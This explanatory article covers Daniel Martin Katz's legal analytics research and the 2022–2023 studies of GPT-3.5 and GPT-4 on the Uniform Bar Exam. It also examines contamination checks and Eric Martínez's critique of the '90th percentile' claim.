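# Daniel Martin Katz, "GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam" and the legal abilities of AI

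## Katz's career, his research before GPT, and the exam he chose

Daniel Martin Katz is a professor at Chicago-Kent College of Law, part of the Illinois Institute of Technology (Illinois Tech), who studies law using statistics and computer science. He is best known for a 2023 paper on OpenAI's GPT-4, a language model. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions and write. Katz and three co-authors reported that GPT-4 scored about 297 of 400 points on the Uniform Bar Exam (UBE), the licensing exam for lawyers in most US states. Illinois Tech announced the result to the press in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023).

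Katz earned a law degree and a master's in public policy from the University of Michigan in 2005, then a doctorate there in political science and public policy in 2011. His dissertation topic was "Modeling the Law as a Complex Adaptive System" (Katz, 2024). A complex adaptive system has many parts that keep adjusting to one another, so the behavior of the whole is hard to work out from the parts. He taught first at Michigan State University, where he co-founded a teaching laboratory called ReInvent Law, and moved to Chicago-Kent in 2015 (Chicago-Kent College of Law, *Daniel Martin Katz*). He is also an affiliate of CodeX, Stanford's center for legal informatics (Stanford Law School, *Daniel Martin Katz*). He has been a regular guest at Bucerius Law School in Hamburg since 2016 and academic director of its Center for Legal Technology and Data Science since 2020 (Bucerius Law School, *Prof.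 Dr. Daniel Katz*). He also co-founded LexPredict, a legal analytics company that the firm Elevate bought in 2018.

### Quantitative legal prediction

Clients mostly want forecasts from their lawyers, such as whether they have a case, what it will cost, and when the other side will settle. In *Quantitative Legal Prediction*, an article in the *Emory Law Journal*, Katz (2013) observed that lawyers base these forecasts on experience, which is a small and skewed sample. A senior lawyer may remember hundreds or thousands of disputes, but never hundreds of thousands, and the memorable ones may be unusual. He used the term "quantitative legal prediction" for making the same forecasts from large collections of records.

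Some of this was already on sale. TyMetrix, a billing-software company, had persuaded its clients to pool their legal bills anonymously. The bills covered more than $42 billion of spending, and a corporation could use them to check what lawyers of a given specialty, city and seniority actually charged. Lawyer Metrics looked for the résumé traits that go with later success at a law firm, and reported that firms often valued the wrong ones. Lex Machina, a spin-off from Stanford, had assembled more than 130,000 cases to forecast patent litigation. A group of academics had built a model that estimated whether a securities class action would settle, and for how much, using only facts known on the day of filing.

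Katz thought document review was the application closest to upending daily practice. In a large lawsuit, each side must hand over its relevant records, and manual review accounted for more than 70% of the cost of producing electronic documents. With "predictive coding", an expert marks a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and a program learns which words, authors and dates go with each mark, then sorts the rest.

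Katz's favorite evidence came from a tournament held during the Supreme Court's 2002–2003 term. Four scholars compared a simple statistical model with elite lawyers and law professors, and the model predicted 75% of the cases correctly, while the experts predicted 59.1%. Katz admitted that there is little market for predicting some eighty Supreme Court cases a year and a large one for predicting ordinary settlements. But he concluded from the tournament that a forecasting program has to match outcomes and need not reason like a lawyer or contain a theory of why judges decide as they do. The way to test such a program is to try it on cases that weren't used to build it.

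Katz was fairly modest about how accurate such forecasts could get. He compared law to the weather rather than the tides. Tides are complicated, but tide tables are precise, while weather more than a week or two ahead is guesswork, and the best anyone can offer is an almanac. He argued that an almanac is still useful, because a farmer who owns one will do better over the years than a farmer who doesn't.

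Katz was blunter about jobs. He imagined 1,000 units of legal work that keep 100 lawyers busy. If software took over 300 of those units, and 15 people trained in both law and technology had to build and run it, 70 traditional jobs would remain and 15 new ones would appear, so 85 people would do the work of 100. Katz made up these numbers, so the example is not evidence of how large the real loss would be. He did predict that meeting the existing demand for legal services would take fewer people, and that the profession would not regain its old size unless it found clients it had never served. In the medium term, he expected humans and machines together to outperform either alone, so he wanted law schools to teach computation and data analysis.

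### The Supreme Court model

Katz then built his own forecasting model with Michael Bommarito, who has worked with him on most of the research described here, and Josh Blackman, a law professor in Houston who had created an online game for predicting Supreme Court decisions. The 2002 tournament model applied only to the nine justices who sat together from 1994 to 2005. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman 2016), published in *PLOS ONE* in 2017, describes a model designed to work for any term and any set of justices. It predicts whether each justice in a case will vote to reverse the decision under review, and the majority of predicted votes gives the predicted outcome.

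The model's inputs come from the Supreme Court Database, in which scholars have coded the Court's decisions back to 1791. The inputs for each vote include the identity of the justice, the kinds of parties, the court the case came from, how that court ruled, the legal issue (one of 384 codes) and the month of argument. Katz and his co-authors added figures they calculated themselves, such as how often the justice had voted to reverse, how often the justice had dissented, and how far the justice's record lay to the left or right of the lower court's ruling. With every category turned into a yes-or-no column, the table had 1,501 columns by 2015. None of them contains legal text, such as briefs, statutes or arguments.

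The model's use of the time between oral argument and decision looks like cheating, because quick decisions tend to be unanimous and the delay therefore carries information about the result. Katz and colleagues reasonably answer that a forecaster could start the delay at zero and update the prediction as the weeks pass. But the accuracy they report is for a forecast made just before the decision, and a forecast made on the day of argument would have less information to use.

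The learning method is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. A decision tree reaches a prediction through a series of questions about a case, such as whether the lower court ruled in a liberal direction or whether the justice usually votes to reverse. A single tree grown on historical data tends to fit accidental patterns in that data. In a random forest, each tree is grown from a random sample of past votes and a random selection of variables, so averaging partly cancels out the errors peculiar to individual trees. The researchers began with 125 trees for 1816, added five each term, and started a new forest when the Court's membership changed.

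To predict a given term, they trained the model only on earlier terms, so a decision from December was not used to predict a case in January of the same term. If they had trained and tested one model on the same two centuries of decisions, a high score would have been little evidence that it could predict new cases.

Katz and colleagues report that their model correctly predicted 70.2% of case outcomes and 71.9% of individual votes, over some 28,000 cases and more than 240,000 votes between 1816 and 2015. Whether that is good depends on how well one could predict without a model. Many lawyers would always guess "reverse", which was right in 63% of cases in the 35 terms before the study. Over the whole period it would have been right in only about 40%, because the Court usually affirmed for most of its history. Guessing whichever outcome was more common over the previous ten years works better,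 with 67.5% accuracy on cases and 66.2% on votes.

The model beats a ten-year tally by 2.7 percentage points on cases and 5.7 on votes, though the vote margin may be smaller, because the paper's detailed results for votes imply an accuracy nearer 70%. On a docket of 80 cases, 2.7 points is about two more correct predictions a year. Simply counting how often the Court has recently reversed would achieve most of the model's 70% accuracy.

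The model's margin over the rule is still real. The researchers handicapped their own model by choosing ten years, which was, with hindsight, close to the best window for the rule. A standard test on the yearly case results puts the odds of so consistent an advantage arising by chance at around 1 in 100,000, though a test that makes fewer assumptions puts them at about 3 in 100. But the advantage varied over time. The model struggled in the early decades, beat the rule for more than a century, and then lost ground to both the ten-year tally and "always reverse" after John Roberts became chief justice in 2005. Katz and his co-authors could not tell whether the Court itself had changed. A lawyer who wanted a forecast in 2017 had little evidence for preferring the model, with its 1,501 columns of data, to a tally.

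### Measuring the complexity of statutes

Katz also studied legal text, which the court model left out. In *A Mathematical Approach to the Study of the United States Code*, Bommarito and Katz (2010) described the main collection of federal statutes as a mathematical object. The Code contains over 22 million words, arranged by subject into volumes called Titles. Their blog post on the project, *Measuring the Complexity of the Law* (Computational Legal Studies, 2010), describes the Code as a hierarchy (Titles contain chapters, which contain sections), a network of provisions that cite one another, and the language attached to both. They compared the Code in October 2008, November 2009 and March 2010 and found that the hierarchy, the network and the amount of language had all grown.

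They next used the same features to rank the Titles by complexity. Katz and Bommarito (2013), in *Measuring the Complexity of the Law*, published in a journal the following year, started from "knowledge acquisition", the effort a reader must make to learn what a body of law contains. Length is part of that effort, which is why earlier studies had counted pages. A reader also has to find the way through nested subdivisions, chase cross-references into other provisions, and cope with the vocabulary. For language they used the number of words, the average word length and a quantity called Shannon entropy, as the blogger Patrick Durusau noted in a commentary on the paper. Entropy measures how varied a text is:

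$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the text that word $i$ makes up. A text that repeats one word has an entropy of zero. A text that uses four words equally often has an entropy of 2 bits, and a richer vocabulary pushes the figure higher.

Separate measures can be combined into one ranking. For example, three imaginary Titles could be ranked on each feature, with 1 as the most complex, and then ordered by their average rank. Equal weights are assumed here to keep the arithmetic simple.

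| Imaginary Title | Subdivisions | Entropy (bits) | Cross-references | Ranks | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 8.5 | 400 | 1, 2, 2 | 1.67 |
| B | 1,000 | 9.5 | 900 | 2, 1, 1 | 1.33 |
| C | 500 | 8.0 | 100 | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 |

Title B ranks as the most complex, although it has half as many subdivisions as A. If structure counts three times as much as each of the other measures, A's average rank becomes 1.4 and B's 1.6, which puts A above B. Any such ranking therefore depends partly on a judgment about weights, and only evidence from readers, such as how long they take to find an answer in each Title, could show which weights are right. Katz and Bommarito offered the framework as a first step.

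A later study, *Complex societies and the growth of the law* (Katz, Coupette and colleagues, 2020), covered a longer period and two countries. It compared yearly snapshots of federal statutes in the United States and Germany from 1994 to 2018.

| | US 1994 | US 2018 | Growth | Germany 1994 | Germany 2018 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 14.0 million | 21.2 million | 51% | 4.5 million | 7.4 million | 64% |
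| Structural elements | 452,400 | 828,100 | 83% | 120,600 | 161,400 | 34% |
| Cross-references | 58,000 | 88,600 | 53% | 76,900 | 139,100 | 81% |

The US word counts leave out appendices, so they are not directly comparable to the 2010 figure of 22 million words. Drafters mostly accommodated new material by adding subdivisions in the US and cross-references in Germany. By 2018, German statutes had one cross-reference for roughly every 53 words, compared with one for every 239 in American statutes. Both practices make readers piece a rule together from more places.

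Official headings were too broad to show which areas of law were growing, since Title 42 alone covers social security, energy policy and space activities. Katz and colleagues instead used an algorithm that follows cross-references at random and groups the chapters it tends to keep moving between, much as a lawyer following citations stays within a topic. Social welfare and financial regulation grew fastest in both countries, and they conclude that the main cause was the expansion of the welfare state, backed by the taxes to pay for it. The topics they labeled account for about 80% of the German growth but only about half of the American, so the explanation is better supported for Germany. The study also leaves out agency regulations, court decisions and state law, which together make up much of what a practicing lawyer reads.

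Katz concluded from this growth that legal services need help from technology. Bommarito and Katz (2022) open *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, their first test of a language model on bar questions, with the claim that an increasingly complex legal system creates a need for technology to help with the quantity, quality and accessibility of legal services. In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, the journal version of the 2023 paper, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) write that a "force multiplier" is "arguably needed" because legal help is expensive and much of the demand for it goes unmet.

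"Arguably" is the right word, because the statute counts show that there is more to read but don't measure how many people go without a lawyer or whether software would reach them. Legislatures can also cut laws. Germany deliberately reduced its federal acts from over 1,800 to about 1,550 between 2005 and 2011, though the total number of words still rose over the whole period. The complexity research does explain why Katz became interested in language models in particular. Legal prose has long sentences, words such as "estoppel" that occur nowhere else, and ordinary words such as "security" that carry special meanings. Earlier software had handled it poorly. A program that could handle that language might help with the reading itself, which the Supreme Court model could not do.

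### The Uniform Bar Exam

Katz wanted a test that lawyers would recognize. In a *Financial Times* interview excerpted on his Chicago-Kent College of Law profile, he said that people would not have grasped the point of a test in a narrow area of law. Nearly every American lawyer has taken a bar exam, typically after four years of college, three years of law school and weeks or months of paid exam preparation. About one in five candidates fails on the first attempt.

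Each state licenses its own lawyers, but most now use the UBE, which the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes. The exam takes twelve hours over two days.

| Part | Content | Time | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multistate Bar Exam (MBE) | 200 multiple-choice questions | 6 hours (1 min 48 s each) | 200 |
| Multistate Essay Exam (MEE) | 6 essays | 3 hours (30 min each) | 120 |
| Multistate Performance Test (MPT) | 2 practical drafting tasks | 3 hours (90 min each) | 80 |

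The MBE has 25 questions in each of seven subjects (civil procedure, constitutional law, contracts, criminal law, evidence, real property and torts) and 25 more that the NCBE is trying out. Most questions describe an invented dispute. In a public sample, a man whose car was hit by a train sues the railroad, and the issue is whether the train blew its whistle. A woman who has lived by the crossing for 15 years was not there that day, but will testify that the trains always whistle. The correct answer is that her testimony is admissible as evidence of a routine practice. In one wrong option, the testimony is inadmissible because she did not witness the accident, and in another, because habit evidence applies only to people and not to businesses. A candidate has to know the rule and also see that the woman's absence does not matter.

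In the essays, test takers analyze a set of facts under the relevant law. The performance tests are closer to office work. One task in July 2022 was to write a memo on a family-law matter in which it was unclear which state's law applied.

Examiners convert raw marks into scaled scores so that results from easier and harder sittings can be compared. Bommarito and Katz estimate that answering about 60% of MBE questions correctly may give a scaled score of 133, which is half of the 266 needed to pass in Illinois, New York and the District of Columbia. At the time of the GPT-4 study, passing scores ranged from 260 to 273, with Arizona's the highest, and 270 was enough in the great majority of UBE states. There is generally no minimum for any single part, so a strong multiple-choice result can make up for weak essays. For example, a candidate with 150 points on the MBE needs only 116 of the 200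 written points to reach 266.

Katz and his co-authors tested the models "zero-shot", meaning that they gave each model the task without first showing it worked examples. When Illinois Tech announced the GPT-4 result, it put the score at the 90th percentile. A percentile is the share of a stated group of test-takers who scored lower, so it depends on the group. Suppose 100 people sit an exam, 30 fail, and one candidate beats 80 of the others. That candidate is at the 80th percentile of everyone who sat the exam, but at about the 71st percentile of the 70 who passed, having beaten 50 of them.

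## The two bar exam experiments, 2022 and 2023

Bommarito and Katz began with the multiple-choice half of the exam, which a program can grade. In December 2022 they bought a 2019 practice MBE from the NCBE and gave it to text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model commonly known as GPT-3.5. Their program sent the model each question with its four options and compared the letters it returned with the answer key. Nobody altered or interpreted the responses by hand.

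### GPT-3.5 on a practice MBE

The wording of a prompt can change how well a language model answers, so Bommarito and Katz tried seven styles. Two asked for a single answer, with or without an explanation. Three asked for a best answer and a backup, either alone, with an explanation, or followed by a request to choose between the two. The last two asked for a ranking of all four options or of the top three. Most styles made little difference, but ranking the top three improved accuracy substantially, for reasons Bommarito and Katz could only guess at. They also varied the model's "temperature", which controls the randomness of its output, and found that it hardly mattered.

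They ran 107 sample exams, 41 of them with the top-three prompt. At its best, GPT-3.5 answered 50.3% of the questions correctly. Guessing would give 25%, and the average student scored 68%, according to the NCBE. The model nearly matched students on evidence (63% against 65%) but scored about half as high as they did on criminal law (35% against 71%).

The 50.3% figure came from the best prompt and settings. Katz and colleagues later told readers to compare their newer results with 42–46%, the range of averages across prompts. Bommarito and Katz also chose the best prompt by its score on the same exam they reported, so a little of its advantage may be luck that would not carry over to new questions.

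Bommarito and Katz then looked at the model's second and third choices to find out why it gave wrong answers. If the model lacked knowledge of a subject, these choices should be no better than guesses. If they were often right, the deliberately confusing wording of the questions might be causing the errors. The right answer was among the model's top two choices 71% of the time and among its top three 88% of the time, which Bommarito and Katz considered very strong. But guessing would score 50% and 75% on those measures, and the 71% includes every question the model got right with its first choice. When its first choice was wrong, its second was right about 42% of the time, compared with 33% for a random pick from the remaining three, so it was only somewhat better than a guess.

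Bommarito and Katz tried fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples of the task. They used 200 simulated bar questions with explanations of the right and wrong answers, and made six versions with different training settings. All six did significantly worse than the original. Two hundred questions is a tiny training set, so this is weak evidence about whether a larger one would help.

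They ended with a forecast that a language model might pass the MBE "within the next 0-18 months". They based it on the history of similar problems and on "anecdotal evidence" about GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. In the later paper, Katz and colleagues instead attributed the forecast to the rate of improvement between older and newer GPT models. The forecast was correct, as GPT-4 passed less than three months later. But it is less impressive than a forecast based only on past trends, because its range started at zero months and it drew on early word of GPT-4.

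### GPT-4 on a newer practice MBE

Shang Gao and Pablo Arredondo of Casetext, a legal technology company, joined Katz and Bommarito for the GPT-4 study. The team had access to GPT-4 before its release, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes Casetext and Stanford's CodeX as "our collaborators" who ran the bar exam, so the study was not an outside audit.

The researchers switched to a newer practice exam of 200 questions from past bar exams, split almost evenly among the seven subjects. They ran each combination of prompt and settings three times and averaged the results. According to Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, they used two prompts at three temperatures, for 18 runs in all. Both prompts asked for the three best answers in ranked order, and one also asked for a justification with legal authority.

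GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 49.2% for an early version of ChatGPT and 45.1% for GPT-3.5. Katz and colleagues call the gain over ChatGPT "a 26% increase", but they mean percentage points. Relative to ChatGPT's score, the increase was about 54%.

| Subject | GPT-3.5, 2022 study (%) | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 study (%) | ChatGPT (%) | GPT-4 (%) | Students (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
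| Contracts | 45 | 37.0 | 48.5 | 88.1 | 70 |
| Evidence | 63 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 85.2 | 65 |
| Criminal law | 35 | 49.8 | 46.3 | 81.1 | 71 |
| Real property | 45 | 52.9 | 67.8 | 79.7 | 65 |
| Constitutional law | 49 | 45.9 | 54.2 | 69.4 | 72 |
| Torts | 62 | 45.7 | 43.2 | 64.9 | 71 |
| Civil procedure | 52 | 39.1 | 34.9 | 61.1 | 59 |
| All subjects | 50.3 | 45.1 | 49.2 | 75.7 | 68 |

GPT-4 was strongest in contracts and weakest in civil procedure, which is also the hardest subject for students. It beat the student average in five subjects and fell below it in constitutional law and torts. It ranked the correct answer last on about 15% of the torts questions.

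The subject scores are imprecise. Each subject has fewer than 30 questions, so one question is worth about 3.5 percentage points, which is more than GPT-4's lead over students in civil procedure. Scores also depend on which exam is used. GPT-3.5 scored 17 points lower in evidence and 15 points higher in criminal law on the second practice exam than on the first. Rerunning the same questions does not reduce the error that comes from the choice of questions.

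Another weakness of the comparison with students is that both papers give the same student average for each subject, although the models took different exams. These averages are a general benchmark for MBE questions, and the 200 questions GPT-4 answered may have been easier or harder for students. With a sample that small, chance in the selection of questions could also move GPT-4's total by about six points either way. That is close to its 7.7-point lead over students but much smaller than its 26.5-point lead over ChatGPT.

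### The essays and drafting tasks

For the written components, Katz and colleagues used the July 2022 bar exam questions, which state bars had posted online. The six essays covered evidence, contracts, corporations, trusts, civil procedure and real property.

Katz and colleagues split each essay question into parts and gave the models one part at a time. In the evidence question, for example, a man is accused of shooting a fellow gang member, and his lawyer objects to three pieces of testimony. A human candidate receives the story and all three objections together and has 30 minutes to write. GPT-4 received the story with one objection at a time, lightly reworded into a full sentence. Katz and colleagues had found that both GPT-4 and ChatGPT gave more detailed answers this way. A person therefore divided up the work for the models, though this probably helped only modestly, since the examiners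 had already numbered the objections.

The first objection was to a detective's expert testimony about gangs. GPT-4 listed all four requirements of the federal rule on experts and applied them to the detective's career. ChatGPT's answer was slightly longer, but it left out one of the requirements and discussed a rule that the question had not raised.

The two performance tests were too long for the public version of ChatGPT, so OpenAI supplied one that could take in about twice as much text. In these tests, the candidate must rely on a packet of invented facts and law and ignore real law. The researchers expected the models to have difficulty with this, and the quality of the answers surprised them. In a dispute over ending a marriage, GPT-4 correctly answered that a court could annul the marriage but had no power over property in another state when the wife had no real ties to the court's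 own state. ChatGPT incorrectly answered that the court had power over the property too.

Two of the authors, a tenured law professor and a licensed attorney, graded the answers together on the usual six-point scale, on which four is generally a pass. They compared the answers with "good" ones by real candidates that state bars had published. They say they graded conservatively, and that colleagues who looked at samples gave the same marks or higher. Martínez later criticized this procedure.

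| Written question | GPT-4 (of 6) | ChatGPT (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Contracts | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Corporations | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Trusts and estates | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Civil procedure | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Real property | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| **Essay average** | **4.2** | **3.0** |
| Performance test 1 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Performance test 2 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| **Performance test average** | **4.2** | **2.8** |

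GPT-4 got its lowest marks on three subquestions. It had trouble deciding who should receive the assets of an invalid trust created by a will. It gave a wrong answer on whether a federal court could still hear a dispute between citizens of different states after another necessary party joined the case. It also misapplied the Rule Against Perpetuities, which limits how long an owner can leave the future ownership of property uncertain. Katz and colleagues note that law students struggle with these topics too, and that most people who pass the bar make mistakes in their essays.

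### How the scores add up to 297

The essays are worth 120 points and the performance tests 80. Taking 4.2 sixths of each and adding the MBE score gives the total:

$$\frac{4.2}{6}\times 120 = 84 \qquad \frac{4.2}{6}\times 80 = 56 \qquad 157 + 84 + 56 = 297$$

The same arithmetic gives ChatGPT 60 and 37 points for its written work, which with 116 from the MBE makes a total of 213. OpenAI lists GPT-4's score as 298. The extra point probably comes from the choice of prompt, because Katz and colleagues wrote in a footnote to their March 2023 draft that the best MBE prompt or settings would bring the total to 298 or higher.

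The 157 is an estimate because the exam uses scaled scores, and the researchers had to approximate the conversion from 75.7% accuracy, or about 151 correct answers out of 200. In its listing for the *MBE Complete Practice Exam*, the NCBE cautions buyers that practice results are not meant to predict scores on the real exam.

Simple proportions reproduce the paper's figures for the written parts, but real bar examiners scale the written marks to the MBE, as Martínez explains, so that the two halves have about the same average and spread. The points for a 4.2 then depend on how everyone else wrote. To take invented numbers, suppose that candidates in one state average 140 on the MBE, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15 points, and that their written answers average 3.5, with a standard deviation of 0.7. A 4.2 is one standard deviation above average and would earn 155 points.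 If the candidates averaged 4.2 instead, the same answers would earn 140. The proportional method could therefore have given GPT-4 too few points or too many. It is a reasonable approximation if four out of six really is a passing mark, since four-sixths of 200 is 133, half of the 266 needed in New York.

GPT-4 would have passed even with a somewhat lower written score. With 157 points on the multiple-choice section, it needed 113 written points to reach a passing score of 270, and it had 140. Under the proportional method, 113 points corresponds to an average mark of about 3.4 out of 6, so it would have failed only if the graders had been too generous by an average of about 0.8 marks. Even Martínez accepts that the essay scores would have to be wildly inaccurate to change the result. But if GPT-4 had written only as well as ChatGPT, its total would have been 254 (157 + 97), and it would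 have failed in every state that uses the exam.

### Contamination

A high score means less if the model saw the questions during training, a problem known as contamination. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised this concern in March 2023, the month of GPT-4's release, in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, a post in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. Their best evidence came from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems posted before September 5, 2021, but none of those they tried from after September 12. OpenAI says the vast majority of the training data ends in September 2021. GPT-4 could also produce a link to the contest a problem came from when given only the problem's title, and it could only have memorized that link.

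This shows that GPT-4 memorized programming problems. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor made an exception for the bar exam, because they inferred from the involvement of Casetext and CodeX that someone had written a new exam. They were mistaken, since the multiple-choice questions came from past bar exams and the essay questions were on public websites along with good answers.

OpenAI checked the exam against its training data. It stripped the spaces and symbols from both, took three random strings of 50 characters from each question, and flagged the question if any of the three appeared in the data. It reports that 0% of the Uniform Bar Exam was contaminated. Katz and colleagues did not discuss contamination in the methods of their March 2023 draft. In the published version, they say they worked with OpenAI to check every question, and they cite this result.

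Narayanan and Kapoor called the method "superficial and sloppy", because a question with its names and numbers changed could go undetected. The risk depends on how heavily the copy was edited. If the edits changed half of the possible 50-character strings, all three samples would miss the copy only one time in eight, and the check would almost certainly not miss twenty such questions in a row. If the edits changed 90% of the strings, the check would miss a copy 73% of the time. A clean result is therefore good evidence that the training data did not contain many exact or lightly edited copies, but it does little to rule out paraphrases. OpenAI also acknowledges that it did not check the much smaller dataset it used to refine the model after its main training.

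The check could at least detect possible problems, since it flagged 39% of the multiple-choice questions on the LSAT, the law school admission test. GPT-4 did worse on the flagged questions than on the others. Across all the exams OpenAI tested, removing flagged questions lowered scores about as often as it raised them.

Dates are better evidence than the string search that the exam questions were not in the training data. Candidates sat the July 2022 essays and performance tests ten months after the main body of training data ends. The NCBE (2021) released the practice MBE on December 1, 2021, also after that point. It sold the exam for $100 and said in *New MBE Complete Practice Exam For Sale Now* that the questions were not in its other study aids. The sudden drop in the Codeforces results in September 2021 supports OpenAI's account of when the data ends. But OpenAI says that a small amount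 of later material did get into the training data, and earlier candidates may have described the MBE questions online from memory, in paraphrases that a string search would miss.

*Caveat Lector* (2024), an article on language models in legal practice, overstates the problem of contamination. It contends that GPT-4 must be assumed to have potentially seen all earlier bar questions with their answers, and that OpenAI's documentation does not say whether anyone checked. The documentation does report a check, and the release dates make the assumption doubtful for this exam. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a study of training models for the MBE, makes the narrower and correct objection that nobody can independently verify the absence of contamination. OpenAI did not publish its training data or describe how it assembled them, so only OpenAI could search them for exam questions, and it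 had a commercial interest in a high score.

Even a model that had never seen these 200 questions would have seen many like them. Narayanan and Kapoor describe memorization as a spectrum, and bar questions test a limited set of rules through similar stories. Human candidates also practice on old questions, so this familiarity does not make the score illegitimate, but it makes the exam a weaker test of how GPT-4 would handle a legal problem unlike any in its training data. The July 2022 written questions are the least exposed to contamination, but they are also the part of the exam whose scores depend on the judgment of two of the paper's authors.

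## The 90th-percentile claim and Martínez's re-evaluation, 2023 to 2024

"GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam" is about GPT-4's score and whether it was high enough to pass. The 90th percentile became the study's best-known number, but it appears only in part of one footnote in the March 2023 draft. Katz and his co-authors wrote there that, on a percentile chart "from a recent exam administration", GPT-4's total would be "approaching the 90th percentile of test-takers", while ChatGPT's would fall below the 10th. They did not name the state or the sitting. Reuters' *Stellar or so-so* (2023), a news article about the later dispute, identified the exam as Illinois's February 2019 bar exam.

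### From a footnote to a headline

OpenAI gave the figure far more prominence when it launched GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. It announced on its research page that the model had scored "around the top 10% of test takers", and it repeated the claim elsewhere on its website and in its technical report. Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT with a law degree from Harvard, looked for the source and found that OpenAI had explained its percentiles for other exams, such as the SAT and the GRE, but that none of the references it cited contained information about the UBE. OpenAI nevertheless called its percentiles conservative, meaning at the lower end of the plausible range.

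Katz and his co-authors gave a percentile in the footnote, although Fast Company Middle East reported that they had not, and that Martínez had implied OpenAI might have inferred the number itself. The researchers had also run the exam for OpenAI, and Katz and Bommarito later defended the 90th percentile to Reuters, so the figure probably came from the researchers.

The claim changed as it spread. In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again*, the legal journalist Ambrogi (2023) reported "around the top 10%" before the paper was available to check. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* credited the figure to Katz and Bommarito. Illinois Tech announced that GPT-4 had scored 75 percent, "good enough to place in the 90th percentile", but the 75 percent was its accuracy on the multiple-choice half (the MBE), while the percentile was for the whole exam.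 Bucerius Law School's *OpenAI and Bucerius Center Collaborate on GPT-4 Evaluation Paper* has almost the same sentence, but with "top 15%". Andreas Oranje's *AI and the Bar Exam*, published in the NCBE's own magazine, described the 90th percentile as a result on the MBE alone.

Casetext, which employed two of the paper's four authors, was selling a legal assistant called CoCounsel. The product, launched on March 1, reviews documents, drafts research memos and helps lawyers prepare for depositions. When OpenAI released GPT-4, Casetext confirmed that CoCounsel ran on it and said in a press release that the implications of the exam result "go far beyond passing the bar exam", as Ambrogi reported. Casetext later pointed to coverage in *The Wall Street Journal*, *The New York Times* and *The Late Show with Stephen Colbert*. Thomson Reuters bought Casetext later in 2023.

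Katz and his co-authors disclosed the Casetext affiliations on the first page of the draft. The conflict of interest matters little for the multiple-choice score, because a program graded the answers and Martínez later reproduced the result. It matters more for the essays, which two of the authors graded. The draft does not identify them, so a reader cannot tell whether either worked for Casetext.

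### February and July

Martínez posted his critique as a working paper in May 2023 and published it in the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law* in March 2024. He had noticed that the bar exam result was out of line with GPT-4's other results. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 80 percentile points on the bar exam, but by only 40 on the LSAT and 36 on GRE verbal, and the two models scored the same on GRE writing. Half of the bar exam is writing, and GPT-4 had done poorly on other writing tests, scoring around the 54th percentile in GRE writing and between the 8th and 22nd in Advanced Placement English literature.

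The NCBE does not publish percentiles for the UBE, so anyone who wants one has to use a substitute. The best known are charts that Illinois published for its own, similar exam until it adopted the UBE in July 2019. A score of 300 is at the 90th percentile on the February 2019 chart but at the 70th on the July 2018 chart.

The gap comes from who takes the exam in February. Most law students graduate in the spring and take the exam in July, and many of those who fail try again in February. In February 2021, Illinois had 426 repeat takers and 284 first-timers. Repeat takers do much worse; in February 2023, 35% of them passed in Illinois, compared with 62% of first-timers. The median score on the February 2019 chart is about 264, which would fail in Illinois today, while the July median is about 282. GPT-4 therefore looked exceptional partly because Katz and his co-authors ranked it against a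 group in which most people had already failed at least once.

About 23% of July candidates nationally are repeat takers, so Martínez also estimated where GPT-4 would rank among first-time takers and among people who passed. He used OpenAI's total of 298, which is 158 on the MBE plus 140 on the written half (the essays and performance tests).

| Comparison group | Whole exam | MBE | Written half |
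|---|---|---|---|
| February takers (Illinois) | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers (Illinois) | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Bucerius's "top 15%" may come from GPT-4's MBE score, which was at the 86th percentile among July takers. Compared with every group of test takers, GPT-4 did much better on multiple-choice questions than on writing, and its written answers were slightly below the median even among July takers.

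According to Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez told a continuing education course for New York lawyers that the most accurate comparison is with first-time test takers, or with people who passed if the percentile is supposed to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. First-timers are the better group for OpenAI's claim, which was about test takers. Many people who passed had no reason to aim higher, since a bar candidate gains little from points above the passing score.

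### How the estimates work

Martínez started his estimate for first-timers from their average MBE score, which the NCBE gives as 143.8. Examiners scale the written half to the MBE, as The Bar Examiner's *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)* confirms, so he assumed the same average for both halves and doubled it to get 287.6 for the whole exam. He also assumed that scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, so he needed the standard deviation as well.

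The NCBE does not publish that number either. Martínez worked it out from New York's passing score of 266 and the share of first-timers there who fell short of it. In a normal distribution, the share of people below a given score determines how many standard deviations that score is from the average. The percentiles in his table imply a standard deviation of about 35 points, which corresponds to about 27% of first-timers scoring below 266. GPT-4's position is then:

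$$z=\frac{298-287.6}{35}\approx 0.30$$

A score 0.30 standard deviations above the average beats about 62% of candidates, which gives the 62nd percentile.

For the comparison with people who passed, Martínez removed every score below 270, the most common passing score. About 31% of first-timers fall below it. GPT-4 beat 62% of all first-timers, but half of the people it beat had failed. Among the 69% who remain, it beat:

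$$\frac{0.617-0.307}{1-0.307}\approx 0.45$$

In his abstract, Martínez places GPT-4 at the 48th percentile of this group, but the correct figure for its score of 298 is the 45th. His table gives the 48th for a score of 300, so he seems to have rounded GPT-4's score up.

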